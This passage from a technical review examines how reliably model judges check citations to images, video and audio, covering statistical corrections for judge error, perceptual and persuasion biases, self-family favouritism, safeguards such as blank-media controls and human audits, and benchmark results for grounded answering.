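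Even a fairly accurate judge can report the wrong percentage of supported facts. The size of the error depends on the judge's sensitivity (the share of supported facts it accepts) and specificity (the share of unsupported facts it rejects).

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and 90 of an answer's 100 facts are supported. The judge accepts 81 of those 90. It also accepts two of the ten unsupported facts, so the reported rate is 83%. If p is the true share of supported facts, then

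observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

| True rate | Accepted correctly | Accepted by mistake | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 2% | 83% |
| 60% | 54% | 8% | 62% |
| 30% | 27% | 14% | 41% |

The judge makes good systems look worse and bad systems look better. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 67%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula for this point:

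(1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)].

Differences between systems also shrink. The first two rows are 30 points apart in reality but only 21 points apart in the observed scores. Rearranging the first equation shows why:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The last bracket is 0.7 here, so the judge reports 70% of any true difference. Solving for p gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

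true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first row, this is (0.83 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70, or 90%. For the second, it is (0.62 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70, or 60%.

#### When the correction fails

The correction works only if the judge can distinguish supported facts from unsupported ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states that sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction, must not be zero. A judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it reports 100% whatever the true rate is, and the true rate can't be recovered. A denominator near zero magnifies errors. If it is 0.1, an error of two points in the observed rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected one.

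*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a practical case in which a judge reported problems in 0% of a batch. Without independent human labels, that result sets no upper limit on the true rate of problems. The paper also warns against using error rates measured on a different kind of unit. By the same reasoning, a judge's error rates on whole sentences can't be used to correct its score for single facts.

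Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from human-labelled examples, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, where q is the observed rate, p the corrected rate, Se sensitivity and Sp specificity:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

n is the number of facts the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unsupported and supported facts that people labelled. Suppose the judge reports 62% for 1,000 facts, and people have labelled 100 examples of each kind. The corrected rate is 60%, plus or minus eight points. Using only human labels for 200 randomly chosen facts would give a margin of about seven points, so at this level of accuracy the human labels are at least as useful on their own.

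Another problem is that the judge may check one system more accurately than another. Suppose the evidence supports 80% of the facts from each of two models. The first model cites pictures, where the judge's sensitivity is 0.9, and the second cites sound, where it is only 0.6. If specificity is 0.8 for both, the observed rates are 76% and 52%. Correcting both with the error rates for pictures gives 80% and 46%, which widens a false gap from 24 points to 34.

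Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this effect in real data from judges that graded two models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind. The corrected estimate's 95% interval ran from 19.4 to 49.3 points behind, so the result looked certain even though it ranked the wrong model first.

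Separate human labels for each model reduce this risk. Fiedler got better results with PPI++, which starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the remaining examples. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In the biology test, PPI++ identified the right model but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure.

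Lee and colleagues show that the basic version of PPI++ becomes biased if the share of correct answers differs between the human-labelled examples and the test. The older correction can handle that difference if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Wan and colleagues report the precision, recall and F1 of MuRGAt's judge but not its specificity, so readers can't directly apply the correction to MuRGAt's scores.

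### Ranking systems and judging single facts

A judge that makes errors can still rank systems correctly. In the equation above, the observed rate rises with the true rate whenever sensitivity + specificity is greater than 1, so if the judge has the same error rates for every system, the better system should still score higher. Errors on individual facts also tend to average out over a large sample. With 100 independent facts from each system, the judge in the example would almost always rank the 90% system above the 60% system.

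The judge's verdicts on single facts are less reliable. Out of 100 facts from the 90% system, the judge rejects 17, nine of which are supported, so a user who deleted every rejected fact would remove more supported facts than unsupported ones. Out of 100 facts from the 60% system, it rejects 38, of which only six are supported. A rejection is therefore much more likely to be correct when the system makes more errors.

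The TREC results show a similar contrast. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a human judge chose the same one of three labels for only 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. Yet the 45 competing systems ranked similarly under GPT-4o's labels and the human labels, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1.

GPT-4o was also more generous than the human judges. With partial support counted as half a point, its labels average 64% and the human labels average 53%, so it could rank the systems reasonably well while overstating how well their citations worked. Some of the disagreement may reflect human mistakes, since another person who rechecked 537 pairs agreed more closely with GPT-4o than with the original judges.

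However, good rankings are not guaranteed. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot replies that people had already voted on. The task was to choose the better reply, so the results apply only indirectly to citations. Agreement on single pairs was low, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the judges' rankings of nine systems and the human ranking ranged from a tau of 0.17 to 0.89.

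Two of the cheapest judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, produced the best rankings even though their kappas were only 0.27 and 0.30. GPT-6 Luna produced the worst. People had a clear preference in 23 comparisons between two systems. Luna's verdicts clearly favored one system in 14 of these, but matched the human preference in only seven. Even with samples of up to 100 verdicts per comparison, Luna failed to reproduce the human preference reliably in 16 of the 23, because a larger sample reduces random errors but doesn't remove a consistent bias toward the wrong system.

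## Why model judges go wrong

A judge may accept "The singer wears a pink shirt" because the frame shows a pink shirt or because the sentence sounds plausible, and the verdict is "yes" either way. A judge that relies on plausibility makes consistent errors. Researchers look for such biases by changing one part of the judge's input, for example by replacing the image with a black one, and measuring how much the verdicts change.

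### Judging without the image

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested models that chose the better of two answers to a question about an image. A choice counted as correct if it matched the human preference. Taking the image away cost the judges less than five points of accuracy. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another. Zou and colleagues call this difference the Image Reliance Score:

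Image Reliance Score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it.

The score is a net figure, so it would also be near zero if the image corrected some choices and made as many others wrong. The judges' preferences are stronger evidence. In one example, a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. The first correctly said that the image doesn't show the name, while the second invented one and claimed that it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the second, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

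Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. To measure it, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without the image, then calculated

informativeness bias = accuracy when the better answer is more informative − accuracy when it is less informative.

As a judge, GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time when the better answer was the more informative one, but only 26.3% of the time, far worse than a coin toss, when it was the less informative one. That is a gap of 59.0 points. Its overall accuracy still looked respectable because the less informative answer was better in only 32% of the benchmark. With equal numbers of both cases, it would have scored about 56%. The bias isn't just a preference for long answers, because the gap was still 44.6 points when the two answers were of similar length.

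Their remedy, BIRCH, has the judge check both answers against the image before choosing between them. The judge corrects or removes unsupported details, for example by changing "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner". It then merges the corrected answers into one reference text and compares the original answers with it. The table shows the effect on GPT-4o of BIRCH and of a simpler method, in which the judge writes its own answer and uses that as the reference.

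| Method | All pairs | Better answer is more informative | Better answer is less informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

The simpler method made the judge reject true details that were missing from its own answer. BIRCH avoids this because its reference covers everything in both answers. BIRCH improved all eight models tested, by up to 9.8 points, but roughly doubled the time needed to judge each pair of answers. GPT-4o still chose wrongly in more than half of the cases where the better answer was less informative.

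The size of this bias does not carry over to checks on single facts. The models tested are now old, and their instructions asked them to value depth and detail as well as accuracy. A judge of one atomic fact has no rival answer to prefer, and splitting the output into facts has already removed most of the extra detail. One finding does carry over, which is that a model can read an image correctly when asked about it and still approve a false statement about it. A checker could adapt BIRCH by having the judge correct the fact to match the segment, then rejecting the fact if the correction changes its meaning, but Zou and colleagues did not test this.

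#### Newer judges

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, ran a test closer to a fact check, in which 26 judges each rated a single answer from 1 to 10. The researchers then swapped the image for a black or unrelated one and asked for a new rating. If y is the first rating and ŷ the second, the drop as a share of the largest possible drop is

(y − ŷ) ÷ (y − 1),

with any rise counted as zero. A good judge should score close to 100%.

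| Judge | Average drop with a black image | Average drop with an unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 68% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 16% |

A 91% drop lowers an answer first rated 9 to 1.7, while a 19% drop lowers it to 7.5. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are about the same age, so choosing a recent model doesn't guarantee that the judge uses the image. Anyone choosing a judge would have to run this test on the specific model.

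### Judging from text alone

Some checks never give the judge the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse a question when the image is blank or wrong. They call a confident answer to such an input a "mirage", a term taken from Asadi and colleagues and unrelated to Martin and colleagues' MiRAGE framework. One of their two judges, GPT-4o mini, received only the text of each response and checked it for signs that the model had detected the problem.

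This text-only judge misread many responses that had flagged the problem. The table covers the untrained models' responses that the study's other judge, which had image captions, identified as flagging it.

| What the model received | Responses that flagged the problem | Wrongly called mirages by the text-only judge |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong image from the same field | 190 | 134 (70.5%) |
| A wrong image from another field | 257 | 171 (66.5%) |
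| A blank image | 136 | 33 (24.3%) |

Part of the problem was the instruction, which Asadi and colleagues wrote for cases where no image was provided. Under this instruction, the judge checks whether the response says an image is missing, so it may not count a response that says the image shows something else.

Human labels confirm that the judge with captions was better. Two annotators labelled 420 responses without knowing either judge's verdict, and a third person settled disagreements. Agreement with the final labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.468 for the text-only judge and 0.628 for the judge with captions. The second judge's stronger model, GPT-5.5, doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-4o mini reached 0.788 with captions and the same instructions.

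When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the images instead of captions, its verdict stayed the same for 97.9% of 12,000 responses. Captions worked almost as well because the task only required knowing roughly what the image showed, such as a chest X-ray or a street. The captions were at most twelve words long, so they would rarely settle an atomic fact about the colour of a shirt or the reading on a gauge, and the judge needs the media to check those facts.

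### A tendency to accept

A judge can use the image and still accept too many wrong answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges by giving them an image, a question and one proposed answer. The questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. On average, the judges rejected only 42.4% of the wrong answers, and they also rejected 23.3% of the right ones.

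Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers, d′, from its willingness to accept an answer, c:

- d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)
- c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0. The averages above give z values of −0.19 and −0.73, so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. A negative c means the judge is biased towards accepting answers. With the same d′ but no bias, the judges would have rejected about 61% of the wrong answers and 39% of the right ones.

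Cai and colleagues then added a plausible explanation to each answer. With plain explanations, rejections fell to 29.7% of wrong answers and 12.6% of right ones. The judges had become more willing to accept any answer (c is about −0.84), with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong (d′ hardly changes). Average accuracy fell by less than two points, because accepting more right answers largely offset accepting more wrong ones. Reporting only accuracy would therefore hide most of the change.

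Generic text that gave no specific support for the answer made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Persuasive arguments worked no better than plain explanations.

The wrong answers in this test were hard to detect, so its rates shouldn't be read as typical. On 70 easier questions with obviously wrong answers, judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one. The judges could answer 93.2% of these questions correctly themselves, so they accepted some wrong answers that they had the ability to reject.

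#### Keeping the argument away from the judge

Decomposition helps here because it removes the answer's reasoning from each fact before the judge receives it. Adding context can bring some of that reasoning back, so the longer version of a fact that Wanner and colleagues give their judge should not include arguments that the fact is true.

Marking the image can also make judges less likely to reject a wrong answer. In a separate test with 12 judges, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that the proposed answer named, even when the answer was wrong. Judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with one, and 50.3% with an explanation and a box. Roy and colleagues' VisExMEM also gives its judge boxes, so it would be worth testing with boxes around the wrong object.

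Prompts offer partial protection. When wrong answers came with persuasive explanations, telling the judge to decide conservatively increased rejections by 25%, and having it answer the question first increased them by 13%. But the effect of the conservative instruction varied by model, raising Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points and lowering InternVL3.5 8B's by one point. A checker that uses probabilities can also raise its threshold for acceptance. This changes the judge's bias toward accepting (c) but not its ability to distinguish supported facts from unsupported ones (d′), so it will also reject more supported facts.

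*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that existing judges reliably rejected a response with false visual claims only if its written reasoning was also corrupted. The paper trains the judge to rank responses by how much of their visual content is wrong, so that fluent reasoning no longer makes up for a false description.

### One modality overriding another

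Suppose a video shows a dog while a cat meows off screen, and an answer includes the claim that a dog is barking, with the soundtrack cited as evidence. A judge given both the picture and the sound might accept the claim because a dog is visible.

The evidence for this kind of error comes mainly from models answering questions, so it applies to judges only by inference. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) found that understanding of sound fell by up to 56% in relative terms when the picture conflicted with it. Sound affects answers about the picture much less. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025), removing the sound lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on visual questions only from 97.9% to 97.2%, while conflicting pictures considerably reduced models' accuracy on questions about sound.

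Text can override sound too. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) found that models followed a text much more often when it conflicted with a recording than when it conflicted with another text. It argues that the models can extract the information from the recording but can't weigh it properly against text. Training the part that converts sound for the language model raised the tendency to follow text by 26.5%, while training the language model itself lowered it by 23.9%.

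*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by switching off parts of audio models. The models still contained the information from the sound, but their processing of the text suppressed it. Copying audio representations from late layers back into earlier ones made the models more balanced. This fix requires access to the model's internals, and the study covered only literal speech, not tone of voice or speaker identity.

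A judge receives the claim it is checking as text. If judges also favor text over audio, a false claim could outweigh the recording that should refute it, which may be one reason some audio models accepted nearly every claim about African-accented speech. Giving a judge the same recording with a true and a false version of each claim would test this directly.

In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to judging, which asked whether a soundtrack and a picture matched. VideoLLaMA 2, a small older model, stayed near chance after three kinds of training. The training changed how often it gave each answer but did not make it better at detecting mismatches. More rejections therefore don't by themselves show that a judge has improved.

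The simplest safeguard is to give the judge only the cited modality. In MuRGAt, for example, if a claim about barking cites the audio, the judge could get the audio without the picture. Facts that need both sound and picture are harder to check this way, but a checker could replace the soundtrack with an unrelated one and see whether the verdict changes, as it should if the judge is using the sound.

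### Changes in wording and between runs

A judge's ratings should stay the same when an image is edited without changing its meaning. Lee, Park and Im made such edits and measured how much the ratings moved, again as a share of the largest possible change. The average was 13% for GPT-5.1 and 25% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, or about one and two points respectively for an answer first rated 9. Some of this movement would occur even if the judge rated an identical image twice, but ratings varied fairly little between runs. For Gemini 3 Pro, the variance was 0.6 between runs and 9.3 between samples. For the much weaker Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it was 1.7 between runs and 4.6 between samples.

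The wording of the instruction can have a larger effect. Ahmed and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-VL 7B to answer directly raised its rate of mirages from 44.7% to 89.9%. The model was answering questions, not judging, but the result suggests that prompts allowing only "yes" or "no" may be risky. If a software error makes a citation point to a black frame, a judge limited to those two answers can't report the problem. A third option for unusable evidence would let the checker catch it.

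Setting the temperature to 0 reduces variation between runs but may not remove it. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a text-only study of invented words, reports that cloud models still varied at this setting. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three rounds for only 32% to 36% of items, compared with 25% expected from coin tosses. These figures are hard to interpret because a locally run model with deterministic output was also unanimous on only 49% to 58% of items, so something other than random sampling must have changed between rounds. Invented words also have no obvious right answer, so close decisions are more likely than when checking a clear photograph.

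A checker can reduce this problem by fixing the prompt and the model version, then testing a sample of facts with several wordings of the same question. If the wording changes which of two systems ranks higher, the difference between them is too small to report as a finding.

### Favouring the judge's own family

MuRGAt uses Gemini models to judge answers that include some from Gemini models, which could bias the scores in Gemini's favour. Wan and colleagues checked for this in the 80 human-scored responses, which came from two Gemini and two Qwen models, and found no systematic bias. The automatic scores ranked the models in the same order as the human scores, with a similar gap between the highest and lowest (23.4 points, compared with 24.4). When Gemini 3 Pro ran every step of the evaluation, it scored its own answers lower (40.0) than those of Gemini 2.5 Flash (44.7).

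The ranking is weak evidence about whether the judge favours Gemini models. People had already placed both Gemini models above both Qwen models, so adding ten points to every Gemini score would leave the order unchanged. The gap between the Gemini and Qwen scores is better evidence, since favouritism should widen it. But judge errors tend to shrink differences between models, and the two effects could cancel out.

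Gemini 3 Pro's scores for its own answers are also less reassuring when compared with the human scores. Averaged over the two datasets, people gave Gemini 3 Pro 33.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 40.9. As judge, Gemini 3 Pro scored its own answers about seven points higher than people did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's about four points higher. With only 20 responses from each model, the three-point difference could easily be chance, but the comparison can't rule out a modest bias.

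The test also had no judge from outside the Gemini family. Even in the version with GPT-5.2, a Gemini model decided whether the media supported each fact. A more informative test would have judges from several model families assess the same human-labelled facts. A judge that favours its own family would accept more unsupported facts from that family's outputs than judges from other families do.

When a model judges its own answers, favouritism is hard to separate from repeated mistakes. The answers in Cai and colleagues' main test came from GPT-5.4 mini. When that model acted as judge, it rejected only 17.7% of the wrong ones, the lowest rate of all 14 judges. It may favour its own wording, but it may also have misread the same chart both when answering and when judging. Using a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution in either case, provided it reads the media about as well.

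### The limits of perception

A judge can't verify a detail it doesn't see. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of tasks correctly on a single try.

They look less reliable on a stricter measure, which requires four correct attempts at each of the four variants, or 16 correct answers in a row.

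| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The five best models averaged 85.8%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on every recorded attempt, and half from tasks it sometimes got right.

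If a judge were right on 97% of facts, with independent errors, it would get every verdict right on a 25-fact answer only 47% of the time. A user who wants to know which sentences to trust would therefore often get at least one wrong verdict.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. This fits Wan and colleagues' finding that reasoning before the verdict did not reliably improve judges of cited evidence.

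These percentages aren't error rates for citation judges. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed, and 58% of the tasks included an image, so the 73% partly reflects the choice of questions. The benchmark also has no video or sound, and its models had to produce an answer, which is usually harder than checking one. But the benchmark shows that the best models of November 2026 still misread ordinary pictures, which limits what better prompts can achieve. Checkers that shrink video frames to save memory make the frames even harder to read.

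### Which safeguards help

#### Claim-only controls

Withholding the media is the easiest way to detect a judge that guesses from the text, since a good judge should then accept almost no claims. CLUE's accuracy fell sharply in this test, and Cai and colleagues found that blank images reduced d′ in 40 of 44 comparisons across 11 judges. Both results suggest that judges use the picture, even if poorly.

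A model that passes the blank-image test can still produce mirages when given the wrong image. Ahmed and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B on valid and blank images only. It produced no mirages on blank images but produced them for 91.6% of wrong images. It had learned to recognise blank images without learning to check whether a real image contained the evidence.

A better control for citations therefore also includes a wrong segment that looks plausible, such as another moment from the same lecture. Such segments are harder to reject. Even after training on every type of invalid image, four versions of the model averaged a mirage rate of 0.4% on blank images but 24.4% on wrong images from the same field. They also declined to answer about 15% of questions with valid images, up from under 3% before training. A judge trained this way could become too strict, so the control should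 measure both the unsupported facts the judge accepts and the supported facts it rejects. Someone must also check that the substitute segment doesn't contain the evidence, since two shots of the same scene may both show it.

#### Repeated sampling

Running the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps when its errors are random. The table shows the chance of a correct majority from five independent runs.

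| Chance of a correct verdict in one run | Chance of a correct majority in five runs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 0% | 0% |

Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs of the judge makes the result worse on facts that the judge usually gets wrong, and can't help with facts that it always gets wrong. On Humanity's First Exam, the second group accounted for about half of the lost reliability. Repetition is still useful because facts with close votes, such as three to two, are good candidates for human review, but a unanimous vote shows only that the judge is consistent.

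#### Several judges

Using different models works better if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 10% of facts. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Now suppose all three are wrong about the same 6% of facts for a shared reason, such as a blurred frame, and only their other errors are independent. The majority is then wrong about 6.5% of the time, and nearly all of those errors are unanimous. Judges that are all wrong about a yes-or-no question must agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

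The evidence on how often models share mistakes is mixed. In one group of spatial tasks, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three variants together caused only 11 failures. But these tasks come from a benchmark built from model failures. *HumanVQA* (2026) looked at 518 image questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly. Eleven strong models all solved the same 261, and nine or more failed on only two. So on ordinary questions that people find easy, a second or third model would often catch the first one's mistake.

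Different models can share a bias even when their individual mistakes vary. Plausible explanations moved 12 of the 14 judges tested by Cai and colleagues towards acceptance, and a vote among those 12 would not correct that. Both judges in the study by Ahmed and colleagues overestimated the rate of mirages, reporting 39.0% and 49.0% on the human-checked set, compared with a human rate of 24.6%, after weighting to match the full pool of responses. Judges also share any fault in the evidence, such as a brief event missing because it fell between the sampled frames.

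#### Human audits

Only a comparison with careful human labels can reveal an error that all the judges share, and the result depends on how people do the checking. *Tri-PvP* (2026), a test of models that receive text, images and sound, reports that its authors agreed with an automatic judge on 97.1% of 800 sampled responses. With a sample this large, chance would change the figure by only about one percentage point. But the authors knew the judge's label when they compared it with their own reading, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

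Ahmed and colleagues hid their two judges' verdicts from the annotators. They deliberately included many cases where the judges disagreed, then weighted the results to match the full set of responses. This makes better use of the annotators' time than a random sample, because disagreements are more likely to contain errors. The sample must also include cases where the judges agreed, or mistakes they share would go unnoticed.

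People make mistakes too. In the same audit, the two annotators gave different labels to 99 of the 420 responses. On the final version of Humanity's First Exam, individual people answered 90.8% of the original tasks correctly, a lower score than the best models got on the full set. HumanVQA includes 18 questions that all eleven strong models got right but at most half of the participants did. An audit therefore needs at least two people who can replay the segment and who label each fact independently, and a third to settle disagreements.

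## What the checks show about current models, and how verdicts are used

Wan and colleagues used their automatic check to compare eight models on 100 questions from each of two video datasets. WorldSense uses everyday videos and mainly tests recognition, while Video-MMMU uses educational videos and requires more reasoning. Each model answered once without citations and once with them. In a third condition, the model added citations to its uncited answer. The table shows the MuRGAt-Score, which combines how often a model cites evidence with how good its citations are.

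| Model | WorldSense, cited while answering | WorldSense, cited afterwards | Video-MMMU, cited while answering | Video-MMMU, cited afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.4 | 69.2 | 56.9 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1 | 60.8 | 41.5 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.7 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 36.9 |
| Molmo2 | 39.7 | 33.2 | 19.3 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 31.3 | 56.3 | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 30.8 | 48.2 | 7.6 | 18.9 |
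| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 29.0 | 45.4 | 9.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 25.5 | 69.4 | 17.5 | 42.3 |

Accurate answers don't guarantee good grounding. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both answered 86.0% of the Video-MMMU questions correctly while citing evidence, but their grounding scores were 41.8 and 56.9. Wan and colleagues suggest that stronger models often answer from what they learned in training and invent citations to match. But the earlier comparison of these two models showed that Gemini 3 Pro scored lower because it left more sentences uncited, not because its citations were worse.

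Requiring models to cite evidence had no consistent effect on their accuracy. Wan and colleagues argue that it slightly hurts accuracy on recognition questions and often helps on reasoning questions, but accuracy fell for five of the eight models on WorldSense and four on Video-MMMU. The largest change was Qwen3-VL-Thinking's rise from 51% to 60% on Video-MMMU, but this was based on only about 100 questions, so part of it could be chance.

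### Adding citations afterwards

On WorldSense, adding citations after the answer was written raised every model's score except Molmo2's. Going back to the video let models find evidence for details they had left uncited. In one example, an answer written with citations had none for a woman's blue overalls, but the version with citations added afterwards cited a frame at 0:03.

For two of the three Gemini models, the improvement came mostly from citing more sentences. Gemini 3 Pro's coverage rose from 78.3% to 97.0%, but its attribution F1 rose only from 64.9 to 67.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 fell. Gemini 3 Flash already cited nearly every checkable sentence, and its gain came from better citations.

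On Video-MMMU, adding citations after writing the answer, rather than while writing it, lowered the Gemini models' attribution F1 by 17 to 24 points. An answer to a physics question mixes what the video shows with outside knowledge and calculation, so many of its statements don't correspond to any particular moment. The model was instructed to add a citation wherever a factual claim lacked one and not to change the text, so it couldn't flag or remove a claim it found no evidence for. In one example, the answer written with citations correctly cited an oscilloscope at 3:45 for a current of 2 amps. The version cited afterwards kept that citation but also attached irrelevant moments at 0:10, 1:05 and 1:20 to other parts of the sentence.

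The four Qwen models improved on Video-MMMU, but from very low scores. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking often failed to write valid timestamps while answering, but a separate pass could fix this.

The comparison also involves two different sets of answers, one that the models wrote under instructions to cite and one that they wrote without them, so the sets may contain different kinds of claims. Removing the citations from the first set and having the models add new ones would isolate the effect of timing.

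### More reasoning and program-guided answers

Wan and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the Gemini 3 models did before answering. The table compares the lowest and highest settings tested.

| Model and dataset | MuRGAt-Score | Coverage | Attribution F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, WorldSense | 45.6 → 51.7 | 69.9% → 78.3% | 64.2 → 64.9 | 62.6% → 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Video-MMMU | 32.4 → 41.8 | 50.0% → 63.4% | 66.3 → 67.3 | 83.2% → 86.0% |
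| Gemini 3 Flash, WorldSense | 69.7 → 64.4 | 98.9% → 95.9% | 70.5 → 66.5 | 70.0% → 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Video-MMMU | 55.3 → 56.9 | 93.4% → 88.2% | 59.5 → 64.5 | 86.3% → 86.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave citations for more of its sentences when it reasoned more, but the citations were hardly any better. Wan and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning disconnects smaller models' answers from the evidence. Gemini 3 Flash's results on WorldSense fit that explanation, but its citations improved on Video-MMMU.

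Gemini 3 Flash wrote the small programs described earlier for WorldSense questions. The programs locate evidence, describe it and combine the descriptions into an answer. The combining step has no access to the video, so it can use only what earlier steps recorded. The system also checks after each step whether the output follows from its evidence.

| Method, Gemini 3 Flash on WorldSense | MuRGAt-Score | Accuracy |
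|---|---|---|
| Cited while answering, high reasoning effort | 64.4 | 66.2% |
| Cited while answering, minimal reasoning effort | 69.7 | 70.0% |
| Cited afterwards | 69.2 | 67.0% |
| Program-guided, average of four versions | 74.0 | 58.8% |

Compared with the first row, the programs raised grounding by an average of 9.6 points and lowered accuracy by 7.4. Compared with the minimal-effort setting, the trade-off looks worse, because grounding rose by only about four points and accuracy fell by 11. Part of the grounding gain may come from the check after each step, which resembles the one that produces the score.

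Accuracy probably fell because an early mistake carries through to the answer. For example, one question asked how many times a high note appears. The right answer was twice, but one program's search returned too many candidates and the program counted them all.

### Newer models

Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 4, but there appear to be no published MuRGAt scores for them. The closest substitute is *EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 24 models on 1,027 questions about 392 videos. Each model had to mark the spans of sound and picture that supported its answer.

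The strict score measures how closely these spans match those that human experts marked. It divides the time the two sets share by the total time they cover together. If an expert marks 0:10–0:20 and the model marks 0:15–0:25, they share five seconds out of 15, which gives 33%. The score for a question is the lower of the results for sound and picture, or zero if the answer is wrong.

Gemini 3.7 Flash did best. It answered 79.4% of questions correctly, but its strict score was only 35.1%, compared with 94.3% for human experts. On the hardest questions, it answered 79.1% correctly, but its strict score was 12.3%. Its overall score was 70.8% under a more lenient measure that counts any overlap with an expert's span as a hit.

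Both scores count wrong answers as zero, so dividing them by accuracy gives the model's average scores on the questions it answered correctly. On those questions, it overlapped at least partly with about 89% of the experts' spans, though its strict score averaged only 44%. It usually found the right part of the video but marked the boundaries poorly.

These figures aren't comparable with MuRGAt-Scores because EvaOmni doesn't check whether a span supports a claim. A model gets no credit for a valid moment that the experts didn't mark. The benchmark does confirm that a newer model can answer accurately with weak grounding. One reason is that some questions don't require the video. Hu and colleagues found that models could answer 14.4% of WorldSense questions correctly from the question and answer options alone.

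### Sending claims back for revision

Developers can also use verdicts to improve an answer before anyone reads it. *CRAFT* does this for reports based on several news videos. A model first extracts atomic claims from each video, then three critics check them:

- An entailment model scores each claim against its cited segment. Scores below 0.05 mean the claim is unsupported, and scores from 0.05 up to 0.5 mean its support is weak.
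- A text classifier finds pairs of claims that may contradict each other.
- A small language model decides which of these contradictions are real and suggests how to fix them.

The extracting model receives this feedback and revises its claims. The loop ends after four rounds, or sooner if the claims stop changing.

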